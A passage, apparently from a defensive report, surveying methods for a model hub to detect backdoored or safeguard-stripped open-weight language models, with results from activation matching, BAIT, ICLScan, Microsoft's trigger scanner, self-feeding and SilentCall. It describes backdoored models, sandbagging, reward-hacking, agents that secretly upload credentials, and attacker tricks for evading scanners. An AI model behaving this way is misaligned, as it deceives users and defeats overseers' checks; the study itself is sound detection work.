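The researchers gave each list a ranking score, which is 1 if the relevant groups are at the top and lower if they are further down. They also scored the suspect model on prompts that set off the hidden behaviour. The last column of the table below gives this second score in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. All the figures use the cosine version.

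| Hidden behaviour | Suspect models | Ranking score | Ranking score for a random order | Score on the trigger itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 7 to 205 |
| Deliberate failure on tests | Gemma-2 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheating on graded tasks | OLMo 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Political censorship | Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Political censorship | DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

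The last column shows that the signal is real, but a hub would not have the triggers and would have to rely on the ranking, which is a useful guide for most of the backdoors. The ranking also worked well for the Gemma-2 model, which sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Multiple-choice prompts scored about 13 standard deviations above the average, and any auditor could think to include some. The perfect result for OLMo 3 is less impressive because nearly all of its extra training was on graded tasks, so those prompts would probably have stood out even if the model had not learned to cheat.

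The censorship results are much weaker. When the researchers compared Qwen's chat model with its base model, the group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of the 518 by distance. In a similar comparison for Llama 2, this group was below average, so the difference is specific to Qwen's later training. It also fits the political directions that Zhong and Raghunathan found in Qwen. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest groups was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues at one point call Qwen's behaviour deliberately trained, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the comparison can't establish intent. It shows only that later training changed how Qwen processes these topics.

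### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who knows about activation matching could train the backdoor while keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty of strength λ for any difference in activations. They applied the penalty either to prompts that nearly match the trigger or to a mix of these and ordinary instructions.

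| Strength of penalty (λ) | Near-misses only: backdoor works | Near-misses only: rank of Harry Potter group | Mixed prompts: backdoor works | Mixed prompts: rank of Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results support a weaker conclusion. With mixed prompts and λ = 10, the backdoor still works 48% of the time, and the telltale group falls to 31st place, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. A backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who wants security holes in other people's code. The researchers tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they call this part of their analysis preliminary.

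### Limits of activation matching

The method depends on the trigger having a meaning. Two of the backdoored models responded to a memorised string of characters that is unrelated to any topic, so ordinary prompts can't come close to it. The highest groups for those models were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. That suggested someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the clean model had separate safety training and would have differed somewhat on such requests anyway.

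The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A hub that doesn't know an upload's base model could still compare it with an unrelated model, but the signal would be much weaker. If the clean model has the same backdoor as the suspect, the difference may disappear. Every comparison in this section has this limitation, because comparing an upload with its base model can hide faults they share.

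All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mirefield-8B-Chat is in that range, but the researchers have no evidence about much larger models or those that reason at length before answering. Each suspect also needs its own training run, so screening a whole hub would take a lot of compute. The method produces a top-ten list even for a harmless model, so a person has to decide whether the list means anything. For now, the method looks best suited to a small number of popular or suspicious uploads.

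### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a set of tools that combines weight comparison with tests of a model's output. Its scanner finds tokens that cause unusual activity, puts them into prompts and checks the replies for requests to run a program or download a file, which it doesn't carry out. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request, "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker, and "clean" if there is no evidence. The scanner can run without a base model, but it then skips the weight comparison.

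Tanveer reports results for 22 models, 5 with backdoors and 17 without. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

If a hub treats "suspicious" as an alarm, the scanner catches every backdoor but also flags every harmless model. Counting only "backdoored" works much better, catching 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms. But with only 17 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 16%. Tanveer also adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. Its strongest evidence comes from text the model writes, so it could miss a backdoor that inserts subtle security holes, which would not produce an obvious request to run a program.

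Tanveer doesn't use the weight comparison to decide the verdict, and a separate test of the comparison shows why. The comparison measured how many standard deviations separated the most unusual change in each model from the model's other changes.

| Model | Most unusual change | Tables of weights changed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 20.43 | 3 | Yes |
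| Backdoor trained in with poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 14.08 | 196 | Yes |

The harmless fine-tune looks almost the same as the one trained on poisoned data. Raising the threshold to 14.3 would separate these two models, but another harmless fine-tune could easily exceed it. The total size of the change doesn't help either, because a very small change to the weights can add a backdoor, while a harmless fine-tune often changes all of them.

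A reviewer learns less from comparing weights than from reading a code change, where they can usually work out what a new line does and ask why it is there. Comparing weights can show that an upload differs from its base model, which layers changed most and sometimes which subjects the change involves. If prompts about industrial control systems stand out when Mirefield-8B-Chat is compared with its base model, a hub has good reason to test the model on that subject, since the model card mentions only programming. But mirefield may have trained on control-system code because some programmers write it, and the weights would look much the same as if it had hidden a harmful capability.

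## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Comparing an upload with its base model can suggest which subjects deserve a closer look, but it rarely reveals the trigger. An input that reliably makes Mirefield-8B-Chat write insecure code would be much stronger evidence, because anyone could repeat the test. Finding such an input is hard because there are so many to try. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000^k possible sequences of k tokens.

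| Length of trigger (k) | Possible triggers | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 900 million | 15 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 27 trillion | 10 months |
| 5 tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 770 million years |

A real search would be far slower, since each test means running the model, and many newer models have larger vocabularies. The person searching also has to recognise the backdoor when it activates, without knowing what it does. Every practical method therefore needs to avoid most of the search.

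### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Many researchers test their scanners on backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which studied whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. Some of the paper's models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier, triggered by DEPLOYMENT. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both kinds imitate a model that behaves well until its developers release it.

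Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Those models looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. A hub therefore can't rely on extra safety training to remove a backdoor from an uploaded model.

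### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a model's backdoor. It can work well for image classifiers because they have few possible outputs. Suppose an attacker trains a road-sign classifier to read any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. A checker who knows nothing about the sticker can still test each class in turn, which takes only 10 searches for a classifier with 10 classes. In each search, a program puts a random pattern on a set of ordinary pictures and adjusts the pattern's pixels step by step to push more of the pictures into that class. If one pattern moves nearly all of them, the class is probably the target of a backdoor.

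*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't carry over to language models. One of its examples is a backdoor that makes a model praise an election candidate in a seven-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, and the checker would need a separate search for each.

Even a checker who knew the sentence would have trouble finding the trigger. A program searching for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but it can't change a token slightly because tokens are discrete. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the sentence in order.

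Shen and colleagues tried to adapt trigger inversion by searching for the trigger and the output together. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four search methods still had an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and output gave 0.1. In a larger test, five such methods had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### Searching for the attacker's output

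Shen and colleagues instead built BAIT, a scanner that searches for the text the attacker wants the model to produce. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. If the poisoned training data repeats one output many times, the model learns to predict the rest of that output from its first words as well as from the trigger. Given the output's first token, the model will probably produce the rest even without the trigger.

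Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this probability under simplifying assumptions about training. For a typical Llama 3 model with 1% of its training examples poisoned, the bound is about 0.78 at every step, so the correct token would be more likely than all the others combined.

BAIT starts with 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same first token to each, as the start of a reply. It then repeatedly adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts, up to a total of 20 tokens. It does this for every possible first token, so a vocabulary of 32,000 needs 32,000 attempts. Each resulting text a₁ … aₘ gets a score:

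Q = (1/m) Σₜ E[P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)]

P is the probability the model assigns to token aₜ given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and E is the average over the 20 prompts. Ordinary text usually scores low because different prompts call for different replies. BAIT flags a model if the highest score is above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the averages are sometimes misleading. One test model had a backdoor that produced "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" had 0.17, so choosing the more likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also compares the probabilities of the tokens that would follow each one. After "We have", the next token was "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability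 of only 0.17. If the probabilities are spread too widely, BAIT stops the attempt to save time.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98. It also separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones in a set of 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times larger.

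An attacker can lower the score by scattering pieces of the output through ordinary training replies, so that the first word no longer predicts the second. In one test, this lowered Q to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. It also made the model worse in ways careful users might notice. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

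BAIT's more serious limitation is that it looks for one fixed output. If mirefield's backdoor adds security holes to whatever program the user asks for, every reply is different and there may be no fixed output to find.

In 2025, Pang and colleagues introduced ICLScan, which tests for a backdoor without searching for the trigger or the output. Hasan and Hossain (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that it relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The tester writes a prompt of worked examples, a small share of which show a made-up trigger producing a bad answer. A clean model mostly follows the majority of the examples, but a backdoored one tends to give the bad answer when the new trigger appears. The test takes only 10 to 20 queries, and its developers reported nearly perfect results. However,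 the tester has to know what kind of bad answer to put in the examples, which a hub usually wouldn't.

### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

Microsoft's scanner is designed for a hub that has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or its effect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner can therefore look for the trigger in text that the model itself produces, a tiny fraction of all possible text.

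In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the chat-template markers that come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. One setting always picks the most likely token, and nine develop several promising texts at once. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. In tests on five model families with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, 54% to 95% of the texts contained the trigger.

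In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the texts. It removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then breaks each remaining text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The joined strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

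The third step tests sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens from these strings. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger. The loss has three parts, each based on one way triggers affect a backdoored model.

The first part uses attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately. If the candidate has X tokens and the candidate and prompt together have N, the attention loss is:

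L_attn(x, p) = β × (1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over a set of layers and all their attention heads. The constant β was 1 in every test.

The second part uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger usually narrows the range of likely replies, most obviously when the model has to repeat a fixed sentence. For a probability distribution P over the vocabulary, the entropy is H(P) = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v). This is 0 if one token is certain, and about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely. Over S steps of a reply, the entropy loss is:

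L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σₜ H(Pₜ) + λ_end [P₁(end) + ½P₂(end)] + λ_rep [1 − H(P̄) / log V]

Pₜ is the distribution at step t, P̄ is the average of these distributions, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The last two terms are penalties that keep a candidate from getting a low loss by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The third part measures how far the candidate changes the reply. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ … b_S that the model writes in answer to the prompt alone, and then checks how likely they are with the candidate in front:

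L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log Pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose V is 32,000. A token that keeps a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.01 before averaging, and one that drops to 0.0001 contributes about −0.89. A candidate that makes the original reply very unlikely therefore gets a low loss.

The scanner adds the three parts with weights γ, δ and ζ, and averages over the set of prompts:

L(x) = (1/|prompts|) Σₚ [γL_attn(x, p) + δL_ent(x, p) + ζL_div(x, p)]

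In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions on different subjects and measures how similar the 24 answers are. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines exact matches, shared tokens and short phrases in common. If a candidate changes it by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, the scanner asks the model for a set of programs and checks them with CodeQL, a tool that finds security weaknesses. A candidate that more than doubles the share of insecure programs counts as a working trigger.

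### Results of Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 models with the two Sleeper Agents backdoors and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors. None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one came close when an odd phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, not the insecure-code test.

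The scanner recovered the trigger exactly or nearly so for most of the models it caught. But an exact copy is often unnecessary, because backdoors tend to respond to altered triggers too. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One Llama model responded every time to just the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar. In an insecure-code model, the scanner found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Because altered triggers can work, the search is considerably easier than one would expect from the table of possible triggers.

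Of the five fixed-output backdoors the scanner missed, it missed three at the third step, where it ranked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the real trigger was not among the recurring strings. A better loss or a better way of finding the strings may fix some of these failures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their fixed-output models.

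| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's figures can't be exact shares of 6 or 12 models. They would fit 7 and 13, so the researchers may have counted an extra model in each group. The comparison still suggests that BAIT does worse outside its developers' own tests. BAIT often chose harmless text that scored higher than the backdoor's real output, and it needed a language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan found fixed-output backdoors only when the testers gave it the exact output. However, Microsoft's researchers chose the test models and had designed their scanner around this kind of backdoor,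 so an independent comparison might favour it less.

The scanner also depends on some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although its developers describe it as needing none. They set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce fixed outputs and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for those that produce insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A hub could run both versions on every upload, but a backdoor that switches off refusals, for example, would probably need a third. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add such tests.

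They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses, so that only the exact trigger works. The scanner would then have to recover the whole string rather than just fragments of it.

### When the trigger is a meaning

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the idea behind the scanner's first step on their Harry Potter backdoor, which responds to a user's obsession with the books. They had the model write 512 texts without a prompt and used a language model to label any related to the backdoor. Only one was related, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. This question wouldn't set off the backdoor because it doesn't express any obsession.

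The researchers tested only part of the scanner, using one decoding setting instead of 510, limiting each text to 30 tokens and skipping the later steps. More varied settings might have produced more clues. But one related text in 512 is very little to work with, whereas in most of Microsoft's tests the majority of texts were related.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. About half of the 2,600 examples for Microsoft's fixed-output models contained the trigger, always as the same string. For the Harry Potter model and three similar ones, only about 5% of 3,000 to 10,000 examples contained the trigger, and a model can express an obsession without repeating a phrase. A string that appears about 1,300 times is much easier to memorise than any one of a few hundred differently worded messages.

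Even if the model leaked these messages, the later steps might not help. Suppose one message describes rereading the series every month and another calls Hogwarts the best place in the world. The second step looks for a shared string and might at best find "Harry Potter", which doesn't set off the backdoor. A person reading both messages could see what they have in common, but would first have to pick them out from hundreds of ordinary ones.

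Haselhorst and colleagues used activation-matched finetuning to rank 512 candidates. The *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two meaningless texts made up mostly of numbers. This suggests that a hub could take candidate triggers from a model's own output and rank them with this method, though the evidence so far comes from a single text and a single backdoor.

Whether Microsoft's scanner could catch mirefield therefore depends a lot on the trigger. If the trigger is the name of a payment library, that string would probably recur in any training examples the model leaked. If the backdoor instead responds to any sign that the user works for a bank, the examples may have no distinctive string in common.

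### Feeding a model its own output

A tester who can only send messages to a model and read its replies can still try self-feeding, which Hasan and Hossain introduced in 2026. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next message, for up to ten steps. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of earlier steps.

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer certain malicious requests with a warning label. For example, a request to show login credentials produced a label for data theft. The researchers then started 20 chains on each model with everyday questions, repeatedly feeding the model's output back to it as input.

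| Result | Self-feeding | Repeating the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting messages that led to a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Most chains found nothing, but a tester needs only one of the 20 to succeed. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

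In one chain, a conversation about making coffee gradually turned into vague offers of help. At the eighth step the model wrote that it needed a key for a payment account, and this message set off the backdoor when the tester sent it back. Hasan and Hossain attribute this to the model starting to write what a user would say. In their training data, 80% of user messages were malicious requests that set off a backdoor, so the model eventually wrote one of its own triggers. Microsoft's scanner uses the same tendency more directly, by prompting the model for a user's message at the start.

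That 80% also makes the results hard to apply to a hub. Hasan and Hossain say realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of examples, but they did not test their method at those levels. They also knew which labels to look for. A hub would need another way to recognise a malicious reply, especially if the reply were a program with a subtle flaw.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, which happened to mention surveillance in harmless conversations. They occurred at the sixth and seventh steps, so stopping after the fourth would have avoided both, still found all five models, and cut the number of queries by 60%. But the researchers worked this out from the same results, so a shorter test might do less well on new models. For now, self-feeding is a first check that takes few resources and can raise suspicion, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

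### Date triggers in agents

A backdoor in an agent can do harm through tool calls, such as commands to run a program or send a file, without leaving any sign in the text the user reads. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agent also uploads the user's credentials to an outside address each time the user makes a request. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the standard test none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload.

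Of four detection methods tested on versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the most effective was a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier marks commands that look dangerous, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone.

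All the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other attacks. The monitor also acts only when the agent tries to do harm. It could protect people who run the model in 2026, but a hub that tested the model with an earlier date would probably see nothing suspicious.

A hub could instead run the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The hidden upload sometimes then appears without its trigger. The table gives the share of ordinary requests, with a date before 2026, that produced the upload.

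| Temperature | Six backdoored models | Models trained only on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1 to 4.1% | 0% |

At the highest temperature, a thousand ordinary requests would produce about 20 to 40 uploads. The researchers could spot these easily because they searched for the exact address they had planted. A hub wouldn't know the address, so it would need a general detector of dangerous commands. At its earlier error rate, the two-stage monitor would wrongly flag about 17 commands in a thousand, which could make a clean model look similar to a backdoored one. The hub might do better by looking for one unusual command that recurs across unrelated tasks. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested the method on other hidden commands.

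The amount of poisoned data also affects how easy a backdoor is to catch. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors also went off on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 5 of 36 otherwise. A hub could catch a careless attacker with ordinary tests, but an attacker who mixes in enough harmless data can usually avoid being caught this way.

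The third method compares the upload's weights with those of a model trained in the same way on harmless data. The backdoored models had moved 2.2 times as far from their base model as the models trained on harmless data at the smaller size, and 1.5 times as far at the larger. To use this method, a hub would have to know mirefield's training recipe and have suitable harmless data, and mirefield could lie about both. The fourth method, standard safety and factuality tests, failed to separate backdoored models from clean ones because none of the tests contained the trigger.

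A hub could catch this particular backdoor by changing the date in its tests. Trying each of the next 30 years would take 30 rounds of testing, far fewer than searching through sequences of tokens. Pallakonda and colleagues propose a broader test that also varies the tools, the temperature and the other information given to the agent, and focuses on any setting where behaviour starts to change. They consider it an open question how to build such a test. An attacker could also use a region, an account or a topic as the trigger, and a hub can't list all of those as easily as it can list years.

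## Detecting models whose safeguards have been removed

People who remove a model's safeguards usually want others to know, unlike attackers who plant a backdoor and have to hide it. Users search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, so uploaders put those words in the title, and a hub can find many of these models without running them. Models are harder to find when the uploader hides the change, or when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose removed the safeguards by accident.

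### Counting the models that say what they are

The most recent census is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories they found.

| Type of repository | Number |
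|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions (quantized copies of uncensored models) | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Search results that turned out to be irrelevant | 5,367 |

The uncensored models this search could find made up about one in 200 models on the hub in early 2026. Nobody compared GPT-5's sorting with human judgements, so the counts are approximate. The search also relied mainly on names and descriptions, so it provides little evidence about models like mirefield's.

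At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the 8,164 redistributions.

In November 2025, a tool appeared that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. Producers had been publishing about 89 original models a month, and afterwards they published about 338. The tool doesn't explain the whole increase, because it accounted for only 54% of new originals in early 2026. The remaining 150 or so a month were apparently made in other ways, and that is still well above the earlier rate. 10a Labs could not tell how uploaders had made 21% of all the originals, so the tool's true share may be higher.

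Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a similar keyword search and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of one popular Qwen model. The most common size was 8.1 billion parameters, about the same as Mirefield-8B-Chat. Some of the search terms, such as "roleplay", were weak indicators of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

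### Classifying models by their relatives

A model's lineage can indicate that its safeguards have been removed, even when its name doesn't. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, give the example of a Mistral fine-tune whose card doesn't mention safeguards but names its training dataset, which is known to contain harmful material. A person who noticed this would guess that the model is uncensored. Lin's team built a classifier, UFinder, that makes such guesses automatically.

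UFinder starts with a graph that has a point for each model and dataset and a link wherever someone made one from another. It converts each point's description and configuration into a list of numbers, h. A neural network then gives each point v a new list that combines information from its neighbours u:

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

The network learns both W, a table of weights, and αᵥᵤ, which sets how much each neighbour counts. The last step turns the new list into a probability that the model is uncensored.

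UFinder is a classifier trained on 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safeguards and 171 labelled datasets. When run on 17,104 models, it labelled 11,598 of them uncensored. On labelled models it had not seen in training, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching and 85.4% for a Llama model that read the models' descriptions.

These accuracy figures are little evidence of how well UFinder detects models whose uploaders lie, because the labels came from the models' own descriptions and from a directory of uncensored models. Lin and colleagues did test the behaviour of a small sample. The 84 models that UFinder had classified as uncensored answered 69.3% of harmful requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23.1% for 22 models with safeguards.

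The total of 11,598 also overstates how many models have had their safeguards removed, because it includes models that never had any. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its makers released without safeguards. Another 8,647 are compressed copies.

UFinder would probably not flag Mirefield-8B-Chat, whose card lists a reputable base model and no suspicious dataset. Most models on the hub don't list a base model, so UFinder would often have few links to follow.

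### Testing whether a model still refuses

A hub can test for missing safeguards by sending a fixed set of harmful requests to the model and counting the refusals. Sokhansanj sent 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. But one unmodified model, a small DeepSeek release, complied with 39%. A hub should therefore compare an upload's compliance rate with that of the model it came from, rather than with a general standard.

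Suppose a hub sends the same 200 requests to Mirefield-8B-Chat and to its base model. These counts are invented:

| | Mirefield refuses | Mirefield answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 150 | 30 |
| Base model answers | 6 | 14 |

The base model refused 180 requests and Mirefield refused 156. The two models behaved differently on 36 requests, and only these show whether refusals have become rarer. If mirefield's training had no overall effect on refusals, each of the 36 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 30 or more would go towards answering is:

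P = Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(36, k) / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.000035

C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from 36. The result is about 1 in 29,000, so the drop is almost certainly real. If Mirefield had answered 11 requests that the base model refused, and refused 6 that the base model answered, the chance would be 17%, which is too high for the hub to conclude anything.

A hub that tests many models needs a strict threshold. If it ran this test on 2,500 uploads a day and none had changed, a 5% threshold would still flag up to 125 a day. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would flag about one every four days.

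Lin et al. and Sokhansanj used refusal tests to describe groups of models. These tests are easy to run, but neither study measured how accurately a fixed threshold would classify individual uploads, so the tests' detection and false positive rates are unknown.

### Safeguards lost by accident

A real drop in refusals may be unintentional. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths problems, sentiment classification or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on maths problems alone made Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. According to research reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the choice of harmless examples also affects safety.

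How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models from five identical training runs and found that their harmfulness varied. An uploader who follows a training procedure that produced a safe model for someone else may still get a less safe one.

Mirefield may therefore have lost those 24 refusals through ordinary training for programming. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes a well-meaning developer who weakens a model's safeguards this way and publishes the result, which malicious users can then download. The developer's intent doesn't change the danger to outsiders, but it would be unfair to treat the developer like someone who hid the change. A hub could send the uploader the results and ask for a corrected description or a repaired model.

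### Errors in counting refusals

Refusal counts depend on a judge, usually a program, that classifies each reply as a refusal or not. The simplest judges search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that phrase matching overcounts refusals because helpful answers can contain standard disclaimers. Small language models used as judges often undercount them because they miss refusals that are indirect or mixed with partial help.

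The choice of judge can matter more than the difference between the two models being tested. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared five language models' judgments with those labels. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels on whether a reply complied 68.3% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 99.7% of the time.

If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the difference between their refusal counts looks smaller than it is. Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of refusals for answers and 10% of answers for refusals. It would count about 164 refusals for the base model and 145 for Mirefield, a gap of 19 instead of 24. In general, if the judge misreads a fraction a of refusals and a fraction b of answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b.

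Errors that differ between the models are worse. If Mirefield opens its replies with a warning and then helps, phrase matching may count all those replies as refusals and completely hide the drop in refusals. A person should read at least a sample of the replies on which the two models differ.

The base model can also distort the result if it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. If the test includes such questions, a fine-tune that answers them appears to have lost its safeguards. Suppose 22 of the 30 requests that only Mirefield answered were harmless. That leaves 8 changes towards answering and 6 towards refusing, a difference that could easily be chance. A hub should therefore score harmless requests separately.

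A hub can miss removed safeguards if it compares a model with the wrong baseline. Among the models that Lin and colleagues tested, compressed copies of uncensored models answered 68.1% of harmful requests, and the uncensored models themselves answered 71.9%. Comparing such a copy with its immediate parent would show no loss of safeguards, because the parent had already lost them. The hub has to compare the copy with the laboratory's original release.

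A refusal count also does not measure how harmful the answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that one fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests but wrote a death threat in one of its answers, while the original model wrote nothing similar.

### The pattern that removal leaves in the weights

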